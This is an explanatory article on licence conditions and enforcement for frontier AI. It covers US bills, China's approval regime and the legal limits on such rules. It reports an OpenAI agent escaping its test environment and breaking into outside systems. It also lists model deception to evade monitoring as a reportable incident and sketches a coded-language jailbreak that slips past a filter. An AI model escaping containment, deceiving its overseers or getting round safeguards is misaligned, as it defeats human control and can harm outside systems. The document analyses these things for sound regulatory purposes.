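# Licence conditions and enforcement discretion for frontier AI deployment

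## What a licence for a frontier AI system is

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Lawmakers usually call the companies that train them developers, and use "deployment" to mean making a model available to others. A licence for such a system is a public authority's permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, usually training or deploying the model. The authority can attach conditions to the licence, and can fine a developer that breaks one or suspend or revoke its licence. Banks and nuclear operators have worked under similar licences for decades. How well a licence works depends on what its conditions require and how the authority responds to breaches. As of December 2026, no US statute written for AI requires such a licence for deployment, although members of Congress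 have proposed this more than once.

### From statute to sanction

A licensing regime starts with a statute that forbids an activity without a licence and names the agency that may grant one. The agency then writes regulations that set out what an applicant has to show and what every licence holder has to do. When the agency issues a licence, it can add conditions specific to the company or the model. A condition might require the developer to keep the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) in a facility that meets a stated security standard, or to repeat certain safety tests every few months. A developer that breaches a condition can be sanctioned.

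Each link limits the next. An agency cannot impose a condition that the statute does not authorise, and a court can strike down a condition that exceeds the agency's power. Some links can also be changed faster than others, which matters a good deal for software. Congress may take years to amend a statute, while an agency can often rewrite a condition in a single licence much faster.

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, is the clearest current US example of the whole chain. However, it would license the private bodies that check AI developers, and the developers themselves would need no licence.

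### Registration, filing and other neighbours

The easiest way to tell a licence from the things around it is to ask whether the authority can refuse.

Unlike licensing, registration normally does not let a regulator block a model by withholding approval. New York has opened a portal through which large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The state learns who the developers are and may act against a company that fails to register, but developers do not need state approval before deploying a model.

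The FRONTIER Act contains a harder case. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee, and would owe $10,000 for each day without one. That looks very much like a licence, since the activity is unlawful without the paperwork. But the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contact people, and the bill gives the Commerce Department no power to reject it because the company's models seem dangerous. It is registration with a stiff penalty. (US administrative law is looser with the word. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, counts registrations and charters as forms of "license". For safety purposes the power to refuse is the part that matters.)

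A filing is a document that a company must send to an authority at a set time. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, by default every three months. They could keep using the models while officials read the summary. China's filing regime for public generative AI services, despite its name, works more like approval.

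Certification means vouching for a fact or for compliance with a standard. The same bill would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and the lead auditor would sign to certify the results. The signature would be evidence but not permission to deploy, because the bill does not bar deployment without it.

Mandatory disclosure requires a company to give certain information to the public or the state. The standard example is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer can still deploy a system if the framework it publishes is weak.

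A contractual software licence has little in common with any of this except the name. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for instance, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. Meta grants that permission as the owner of the software, and Meta itself has to sue if a user breaks the terms.

### What the licence attaches to

Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at RAND, sets out the options for the US in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024). He splits the making of a frontier system into acquiring hardware, training the model and deploying it, and points out that a government could require a licence at any of these stages or a single licence across all of them. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another before offering the finished model to customers.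 A regulator could also use the deployment licence to influence training, by granting it only to models whose developers had trained them securely.

A licence for deployment is attractive because by then people have tested the model and the regulator can decide on evidence. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls this "release gate regulation", in which a regulator looks at independent test results and can demand more tests or safeguards before it authorises release.

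But some of the harm can come before deployment. Smith's example was a foreign state stealing a model from a badly secured computing cluster during training. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a different case from that month, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during an evaluation and broke into outside systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The agent was running on two of the company's models, one of them an internal prototype. The FRONTIER Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, and excludes access mainly for development or evaluation. A licence for deployment alone would therefore not have covered the prototype. A licence for training might not have helped either, unless its conditions also covered how the company tests the models it has trained.

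Licensing the training run makes the regulator decide earlier. Belfield sketches a gradual path: developers first notify the government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval of the kind regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. A refusal then costs the developer less than one after months of computing. But the regulator has to judge a model that nobody has built yet, and Belfield notes that people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after deployment.

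A government can also license the company. Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed this in October 2026, in a framework that she has not yet turned into a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, a smaller one would apply to a new federal authority, and every charter would need reapproval after ten years. Conditions on a company can cover things that conditions on a model cannot, such as Jayapal's requirement for an independent chief safety officer and her ban on owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. I suspect the sanction is the weak point for any regulator.

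Revoking a charter would close a business and cut off all its customers, so it would be hard to do over a late test report. Besides the charter, Jayapal's framework would require high-risk systems to get separate federal approval before release.

The narrowest option is a licence for a single deployment. The same model can run on the developer's own servers, where staff can monitor its use and switch it off, or be released as downloadable weights, which anyone can copy and modify and no regulator can recall. A deployment licence could allow hosted access but refuse publication of the weights, whereas a licence for the model itself would have to treat both alike or set different conditions for each. The FRONTIER Act makes the same distinction without requiring a licence. It counts releasing a model's weights, or switching on a new fine-tuning feature, as a "substantial modification" if the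 change calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk, and the developer would then have to publish a new report.

### Which models and developers count

Any such regime has to define which systems count as frontier AI. Most US texts begin with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, and usually set the threshold at 10²⁶. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of that threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" from 10²⁵.

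Compute is used as a proxy for dangerous capabilities. Belfield argues that a regulator would rather go by capabilities but cannot know them in time, whereas a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts. He adds that this argument depends on compute continuing to drive progress, and that large algorithmic improvements would weaken it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the World Internet Conference, instead defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed compute figure. That definition will stay useful for longer, but it is much harder for a company to apply to itself on any given day. If a statute imposes daily fines, companies need to be able to tell whether they have crossed the threshold.

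Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer enters the lowest tier by training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Whether it moves to a higher tier depends on its revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Public report on each new or substantially modified model; incident reports within 72 hours |
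| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published risk framework; annual outside audit; registration; regular reports on internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The duties accumulate, as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains, so a very large developer owes everything in the table.

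The compute count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward), so a model that starts just under the threshold can cross it later. The count excludes the compute a model uses while answering, although Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh say this is one reason recent models are better at complex problems.

A developer must also meet both money tests to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion and sold almost nothing would stay in the bottom tier, where it would not need an audit or a published framework. Anthropic has circulated a rival draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the policy framework behind it would cover a developer of very large models with either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. That framework would cover the laboratory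 on its spending alone.

The bill's oddest feature is that its thresholds can only go up. It requires the Commerce Department to set them so that they capture the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, but it only lets the department "increase" them. If better algorithms made a dangerous model possible at 10²⁵ operations, only Congress could lower the threshold, by amending the statute.

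### How the proposal arose, 2023–24

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought AI licensing to wide attention in May 2023, when he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above some level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, became the main academic reference. It argued for safety standards, and for registration and reporting so that governments could see what developers were doing, and treated licensing as one of several ways to make developers comply. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released a bipartisan framework under which an independent oversight body would license developers of advanced models, but Congress did not enact it.

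Smith's article followed in January 2024. He supported licensing but spent much of the article on how it could go wrong. He warned that loopholes or an incompetent agency could leave serious risks uncovered, and that sprawling rules could entrench a few powerful companies. He described the science of AI evaluation as still in its infancy and noted that machine-learning expertise was mostly in industry and universities, so it was unclear who in government would judge an application. His definition of licensing was also loose. He wrote of developers registering with a government body that would then require certain practices of them, and such a regime could exist without anyone ever refusing an application.

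By 2026 the leading House bill had kept the compute threshold from those years but replaced the licence for developers with disclosure, outside checks, and an emergency power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

### The position in December 2026

China comes closest to licensing, through its filing regime. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, require documentation, risk assessment and notice to the European Commission, but not prior permission. In the US, California's disclosure law is in force, and those of New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Illinois's outside audits begin in 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. There is no federal frontier AI statute, only proposals in Congress and a voluntary accord between the government and the leading companies. The export controls that the government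 placed on two Anthropic models in June 2026 lasted only until the end of that month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In Congress, Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not signed on to her changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A second bipartisan group has published an outline of a SAFE AI Act, with civil penalties and emergency powers, but no bill text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Mondaq (2026) reports that the UK has a private member's bill to prohibit superintelligence and that its government has rejected a separate proposal for shutdown powers. On 4 December, AP found no clear consensus in Washington on what a final law would contain (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their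 sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

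## Licence conditions and what they can require

A licence condition has five parts: which party it binds, what triggers it, what standard that party must meet, what evidence it must produce, and what happens if it fails. Statutory duties have the same parts. No US AI statute yet requires a licence to deploy a frontier model, so a duty proposed in the FRONTIER Act can serve as an example. The text its sponsors filed in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 would require developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

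That reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue. It begins when the developer has enough information to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The bill lists four kinds of incident: unauthorised access to the model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of the model, and deception by the model to get around its developer's monitoring. Deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer must report the incident within the deadline, giving its date, explaining why it qualifies, and stating whether it involved internal use. Violations carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million each, with each day counted separately, and possibly a court injunction.

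The bill also requires a report to law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the 24 hours begin only when the developer "discovers" the incident. A developer that strongly suspects an incident but has not confirmed it could therefore owe Commerce a report before the 24-hour period for the more urgent report begins.

A licence condition that names only the licensed company may not bind a contractor that does part of the work. The bill avoids this problem for verifiers. A subcontractor takes on every obligation that applies to its share of the work, and the verifier stays responsible for the whole.

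When writing a licence condition, drafters most easily neglect to specify who must supply the evidence. If the condition requires the developer to show that a safeguard works, a developer with no test results is in breach. If the regulator must show that the safeguard failed, it cannot establish a breach by the same developer without gathering proof, most of which is on the developer's own servers.

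### Before deployment and after it

Some conditions apply before a developer deploys a model, and others apply for as long as the model is in use. The FRONTIER Act includes both kinds. It requires a public report on a new model, including the results of any catastrophic risk assessments, no later than deployment. It also requires large developers to comply with their own published risk frameworks at all times.

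Pre-deployment conditions are easy to enforce where the regulator can withhold permission, because a developer that wants to launch has a reason to produce the evidence. However, that evidence covers the model only as it was when tested.

Some requirements make sense only as continuing conditions. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that penalties would reach $2 million a day and that the bill was still in committee in late November. A shutdown drill at launch would be little assurance if the company later moved the model to a partner's servers and could no longer switch it off. A developer that published its weights could not meet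 the condition, since it cannot stop copies running on other people's computers. Unless the department's rules made an exception, the duty would work much like a ban on releasing the weights of any covered system.

However, the duty would cover few systems at launch. According to Broadband Breakfast, an operator that offers a system to others would be covered only if it earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. A wholly new system would therefore not be covered in its first year, when people know least about it.

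### One condition written three ways

A prescriptive condition requires a specific action, such as running a particular filter. A performance condition requires a result and leaves the method to the licence holder. A process condition requires a procedure, such as testing and repair, but does not guarantee a particular result. The example wordings below are for a regulator that wants to stop a licensed model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. None comes from a statute, although the phrase about public availability follows the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk.

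| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Prescriptive | The developer shall run filter F, version 3, on every request and every answer, and shall block any exchange that the filter flags as concerning biological weapons. |
| Performance | The developer shall ensure that the deployed model gives no user assistance, beyond what is publicly available, that would materially help in developing or releasing a biological weapon. |
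| Process | Every three months the developer shall have a qualified outside team try to obtain such assistance. Within 72 hours of learning of any method that works, the developer shall report it to the regulator. Within seven days it shall block the method or suspend the affected service. |

Suppose someone finds a new jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Users write in an invented code that the model can interpret but filter F does not detect.

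Under the prescriptive condition, the developer is still compliant because the filter is running and has flagged nothing. The developer has no legal reason to do more until the regulator notices the problem and amends the licence.

Under the performance condition, the developer is in breach from the first useful answer, whether or not it could have known. This is the right verdict, but the regulator may struggle to prove it, because an expert has to show that the help was material and that nobody could have found it elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this problem by excluding information that is publicly accessible in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer could not excuse its model by pointing to a rival chatbot that gives the same recipe. It is less clear what happens once someone posts the chatbot's recipe on a website. Strict liability may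 also lead a developer that faces a fine for attacks it cannot foresee to refuse large numbers of legitimate biology questions, or to stop looking very hard for its own failures.

A regulator could make the result easier to measure, for instance by allowing no more than one success in 10,000 attempts with an official set of attacks. That would settle most arguments about proof. But the set would not include the new jailbreak, so the developer would pass the test even while the jailbreak was getting prohibited output from its model.

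Under the process condition, the jailbreak starts the 72-hour and seven-day clocks, and the developer is in breach only if it misses either deadline. This is fairer to the developer and gives the regulator information early. But if users find a new jailbreak every week, the developer could meet every deadline while the model still gives dangerous help most of the time.

A model update affects each condition differently. Suppose the developer trains the model further and deploys the new version the day after a quarterly test. The prescriptive condition still requires version 3 of the filter, which was built for the old model, and the developer may need the regulator's permission to install a better one. The performance condition applies to the new model as written, but all the test results are for the old one. Under the process condition, the new model could run for almost three months before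 the outside team tested it. The drafter can fix that by requiring a test before each significant update, but must then define "significant".

A sensible licence would rely mainly on a process condition and add a performance condition, so that repeated failure is a breach even if the developer followed the procedure. Prescriptive terms suit matters where the regulator already knows what works and good practice changes slowly, such as physical access to the machines that store the weights.

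### The verifier's licence in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would license independent verification organisations, the private bodies that very large developers would have to hire to assess their risk controls. Developers themselves would have only statutory duties.

In September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Representative Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November. Lau and colleagues write that the revision would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build new models. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), so the July text was still the only complete version.

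Under that text a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan that sets out:

- the benchmarks and methods it will use to judge a developer's risk controls;
- how it will prescribe corrective action and check that the developer has taken it;
- how it will keep its methods up to date as the technology changes;
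- which subcontractors it will use;
- the technical qualifications of the people who will do the work.

The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the bill's benchmark. The rules could require further findings, and expert panels would advise on granting and revoking licences.

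In effect, the plan sets the licence conditions. The applicant writes the plan, the Under Secretary approves it, and the verifier can lose its licence for departing from it. This leaves much of the work of devising tests to people who may know more about them than the government does. It also means that two verifiers could hold the same licence on quite different terms.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on finding any one of the following:

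1. The verifier's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
2. The verifier has departed from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
3. A material change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
4. Models that it verified fall short of the benchmark, or have done so.
5. New technology has made its methods obsolete.
6. It has failed to comply with its obligations under the bill's section on verification.

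These vary a good deal in severity. The findings on the plan and on independence all require something "material". The finding on general non-compliance does not, and the obligations it refers to include a report at least every six months. Read literally, a report one day late would cost a verifier its licence. Perhaps the Under Secretary's rules could soften this, or perhaps no official would ever make the finding over something so small. (Whether a regulator should have to revoke at all is a matter of enforcement discretion.)

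The finding that models fall short is a performance condition. To defend itself against this finding, a verifier must prove that it identified the relevant failure in a report and recommended adequate corrective action. It must also prove that the failure occurred because the developer ignored that advice, and that no deficiency in the verifier's own work contributed to it.

In the invented code example, suppose the jailbreak succeeds in June. The verifier keeps its licence if it warned in March that the filter missed coded requests and recommended a fix that would have worked, but the developer ignored it. If the developer applied the fix and it didn't work, the verifier has no defence. If nobody foresaw the jailbreak, the verifier has no report to rely on, so it has no defence if the model falls below the benchmark as a result, however careful the verifier was. A prudent verifier would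 therefore report every weakness it could imagine, which might make the serious ones harder to notice.

The licence matters even more because the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits, leaving loss of the licence as the main penalty for ordinary carelessness. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims for losses when a catastrophic risk materialises in a model it assessed. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

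A developer must hire a verifier, give it access, and reply to its report within 14 days with the actions it "has taken or intends to take". The verifier then gives an opinion on whether those actions are adequate, which the developer must send to the Under Secretary. Failing any of these duties carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but the penalty clause does not list failing to carry out the recommendations or falling short of the benchmark. A developer could therefore reply that it intends to do very little, have the verifier judge its response inadequate, and owe no penalty. It would be liable under another section if it had broken its own published framework, and the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order if the danger became imminent. Otherwise, the government has few options besides publicity and further assessments.

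Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of verification, praised the bill for holding both AI companies and verifiers accountable to one standard. The penalty clause hardly supports that claim for the companies. Fathom comes closer to the problem when it asks for the government to have tools to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

The clause also seems to cite the wrong subsection. It penalises developers for violating subsection (k), which lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and places no duty on developers. The duty to keep records is in subsection (l), which the clause omits.

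### Is the benchmark definite enough?

The bill's benchmark is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. In the simplest form of this test, mitigation is acceptable if the expected benefit *B* is greater than *p* × *H*, where *p* is the probability of a catastrophe and *H* is the harm it would do.

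Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year, and the catastrophe is an engineered pandemic that kills a million people. If each death counts as a $10 million loss, *H* is $10 trillion. At a yearly probability of 1 in 100, the expected harm is $100 billion and the model fails, but at 1 in 1,000 it is $10 billion and the model passes. Two competent verifiers could easily differ by a factor of ten on this probability, because such a pandemic has never happened. The bill also does not specify the value of a life, or whether to count benefits over a year or over the model's lifetime.

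The example also shows how permissive the test can be. Many people would object to a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a million deaths, whatever the benefits. Because the test weighs benefits against harm, a developer whose model became twice as valuable could, on paper, accept twice the expected harm. The definition also doesn't require a cheap extra safeguard once the benefits outweigh the expected harm.

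There is still a reasonable case for the test. Drug regulators routinely weigh benefits against risks, and a fixed numerical limit in a statute would soon be out of date. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes the definition as the benchmark for verifiers' assessments, a more modest role than a rule that developers must obey. Verifiers are supposed to turn it into specific tests in their plans, and the Under Secretary judges whether those tests are good enough.

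In that role the benchmark is probably workable, because an expert official can compare plans, give reasons and build up a practice. But drug regulators have trial data on both benefits and harms, while a verifier would have very little data on catastrophic harms. Revoking a licence because a model has "failed to achieve" the benchmark would be hard to defend unless something had plainly gone wrong. The test would also be too vague to use unchanged as a licence condition for developers, with a daily fine attached. US courts can set aside penalties under rules that do not give fair notice of what they forbid. A regulator would have to convert the test into something a company could check, such as a maximum success rate in a specified trial.

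### The First Amendment

In the US, a licence for AI models would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. Courts call a requirement to get official permission before speaking a "prior restraint" and treat it with great suspicion. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether licensing AI models would count as one. Mark and Scher both work for organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, so their concessions to developers are more credible than their reassurances. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or the output of a language model is speech.

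They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model. People write these algorithms in ordinary programming languages and discuss them with one another. The main precedent is *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about a man who needed a government licence to export his encryption program. A district court accepted that his code was speech, but the decision doesn't bind other courts.

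They argue that weights are different because people don't discuss individual parameters. The numbers are instructions to a machine, much like the compiled "object code" that the appeal court in *Bernstein* declined to treat as speech. They acknowledge the obvious reply that these numbers serve to produce language, so a court may find it artificial to separate what the model does from what it expresses.

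Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect a model's outputs as the amplified speech of the person using it. They do not expect courts to recognise the model as a speaker in its own right. Listeners also have First Amendment rights, and the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive even foreign propaganda.

If they are right about outputs, a deployment licence restricts speech even though weights are unprotected. The licence could still be lawful, because courts allow what Mark and Scher call administrative prior restraints if the scheme has clear standards for approval, prompt decisions and judicial review, and if the government has to justify a refusal. The FRONTIER Act's benchmark would do badly on the requirement for clear standards if Congress ever used it to license developers. An official who could refuse a model because its risks seemed to outweigh its benefits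 would have the kind of open-ended discretion that courts have struck down in other licensing laws.

The legal test also depends on whether a condition targets particular content. If it does, it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, a test known as strict scrutiny that few laws survive. A content-neutral condition only has to be substantially related to an important interest. Mark and Scher would like courts to treat safety tests as neutral because they target dangerous conduct, but they accept that a rule against bioweapon instructions may well count as content-based.

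Of the three wordings above, the filter condition looks too broad, because the filter blocks any flagged exchange about biological weapons, including a historian's questions about the Soviet programme. The performance and process conditions cover only material help that is not already public, so a court could more easily call them narrow. Mark and Scher suggest basing the tests on the developers' own safety frameworks, to help show that the rule covers no more than it must.

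Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to support the government's interest. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even training in law and conflict resolution, and did not require proof that the groups were about to attack the US. Help with biological weapons is a close analogy. The risk of losing control of an AI system is a weaker one, and Mark and Scher concede that some courts may find that risk too abstract. They also point out that courts have upheld limits on software for simulating nuclear reactors and on code for making untraceable guns, mostly because of what the software does.

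Developers could argue that mandatory safety tests change what a model says on unrelated subjects, because nobody fully understands the effects of training. For example, researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in other conversations. Mark and Scher reply that the tests are meant to prevent catastrophe, and that a better understanding of models could probably reduce the side effects. This reply is weak, since a court would have to decide before researchers have that understanding.

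### Authority from Congress and the end of deference

The Supreme Court has made it harder for agencies to show that Congress authorised their actions. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political significance. The Environmental Protection Agency therefore could not use a general phrase in the Clean Air Act to push power companies from coal to other energy sources.

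Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing is a major question, and they find no agency with the authority to do it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can publish standards but cannot enforce them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act. They read that Act as a law for securing supplies of critical materials and consider it a poor basis for restricting software. No court tested that reading before President Trump revoked the order. However, the government placed export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 without a new statute.

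Congress can solve the problem raised by *West Virginia* by legislating. The statute does not have to list every condition, but it must make clear that the agency has the power to impose conditions of that kind, such as limits on releasing weights. Because Congress cannot hand over its lawmaking power, the statute must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, which is a much easier requirement to meet. The Court has accepted an instruction to set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health", so a test of benefits against risks would very likely pass. Wording that meets the requirements for delegating a power can still be too vague to justify a fine.

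For forty years, under a 1984 case called *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive. Mark and Scher explain that under an older case, *Skidmore* (1944), judges should consider how thorough and well reasoned the view is and whether the agency has held it consistently. An AI regulator may find consistency difficult because it will probably have to revise its views often.

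The Under Secretary could try to close the gap in the FRONTIER Act's penalties by requiring every developer's risk framework to include a promise to follow the verifier's recommendations. A developer that broke its framework would then face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill lets the Under Secretary set "minimum requirements" for frameworks, and under *Chevron* a court might well have accepted that this was enough authority for the requirement. After *Loper Bright*, the developer could ask a judge to decide the question afresh and point out that Congress listed the penalties for ignoring verifiers and left this one out.

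*Loper Bright* leaves agencies more room than this suggests. It concerns the meaning of statutes, and courts still give agencies considerable latitude on technical facts, provided they examine the evidence and explain their decisions. Congress can also expressly give an agency the job of defining a term, as the bill does with the criteria for a "substantial modification". A judge would then mainly ask whether the agency had stayed within that grant and acted reasonably. A licensing statute is therefore safest if it expressly names the important powers, including any power to make developers act on a verifier's advice, and expressly delegates the technical definitions.

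## Approval before deployment

A licensing statute must also specify what happens when the regulator does not respond to an application. Under prior approval, deployment is unlawful until the regulator approves it, so a developer that applied in March and has heard nothing by September still cannot legally release its model.

A deadline for the regulator's decision does not by itself allow deployment. If the regulator misses it, the statute may entitle the developer to a refund of its fee or let it ask a court to order a decision, but the developer still cannot release the model. If the developer may deploy once the deadline passes, the rule is notice and objection, even if the developer's filing is called an application.

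A prior approval rule can also place the burden of proof on either the developer or the regulator. US drug law places it on the manufacturer, which must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. An AI statute could instead require the regulator to approve every model unless it finds a danger. The developer would then have less to prove but would still have to wait for approval before deployment.

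### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a US Senate bill, would ban the deployment of any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless the developer is complying with the bill's other duties. At first glance, this resembles a prior approval rule. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025, two years after they proposed a licensing body for AI.

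Those duties are to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and to give the department, on request, the materials it needs to run the programme. The bill lists the model's code, training data and weights, the software that puts the model into use, and detailed information about its training and architecture. Anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system counts as a developer, as does a company that takes steps to start the training run. A company that downloads an open model and substantially modifies it could therefore receive a request for training data it has never seen.

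A developer that breaks either the duties or the ban would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no stated maximum. In the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, $1 million is the maximum. A court could not go below the minimum for a trivial breach, so a developer that handed over one document 30 days late would owe at least $30 million. This would apply even if it had kept the model in-house, because only the ban depends on deployment.

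Despite the ban, a developer would not need approval to deploy a model, and the Secretary of Energy would have no power to give or refuse it. The department would "offer" testing, write the developer a report on the risks it found, and recommend ways to contain them, but the bill sets no pass mark. The department would not have to finish testing before deployment, or even start. A developer that had joined the programme and answered every request could deploy the next day, even if the department's testers had just found that the model helps people build weapons.

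Officials could still slow a release. The bill does not define "participate", so the department might argue that a developer has not participated until testing is complete. It could also keep asking for more material, and the developer would be out of compliance until it replied. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide what "participate" means without deferring to the department, and the bill's lack of any power to refuse would count against the department. The ban also has no start date, although the department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Read literally, the bill would stop anyone from deploying a covered model during those 90 days, because there would be no programme to join. A court would probably avoid that reading.

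A commentary in Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill gives the department no oversight power and no new money. It still calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme because of the penalties, and predicts that it would be certain to grow into active regulation. "Certain" is too strong, but the bill does prepare for regulation by requiring the Secretary to send Congress, within 360 days, a plan for permanent oversight that includes recommended licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

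The bill has not advanced so far. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no action by June 2026 beyond referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. In September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the sponsors were pressing for a vote after AI agents had broken into outside systems, but that the House Speaker and President Trump opposed new rules. Any new version next year would go to a Congress where, as Lau and colleagues report, Democrats will control both chambers.

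A narrower House bill, the ATOMIC Act, would have the same department test models for nuclear risks only. KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* reports that it would cover companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years. They would have to give the department secure access to their models, and the department would report its findings to Congress.

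### China's filing regime

China has the only large working system in which public AI services need official approval before launch. Its rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial compliance site, the draft of April 2023 would have required every provider to pass a security assessment before launch. After objections from Baidu and other companies, the final rules kept the assessment only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise the public. In practice, that includes most public chatbots. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

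A provider first assesses its own service. It then files the results with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, along with a list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for labelling training data. The provincial office reviews the file and passes it to the national office for a second review. Tech Jacks Solutions, a site that sells compliance help, estimates that the process takes three to six months. An application that only calls a model already on file needs just a local registration, which the site estimates takes two to three months. Both estimates are best treated as rough.

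The tests follow a standard that a national committee issued in February 2024. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it covers training data, the model, safety measures and the assessment itself. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions spread over 31 risks, from subversion to discrimination and breach of copyright. Under the 2024 text, at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set that it ought to answer. The 5% limit discourages a provider from making its model refuse everything in order to pass. The provider must also filter illegal content out of the training data at several stages. Chinese analysts call this approach "safe in, safe out", according to ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*.

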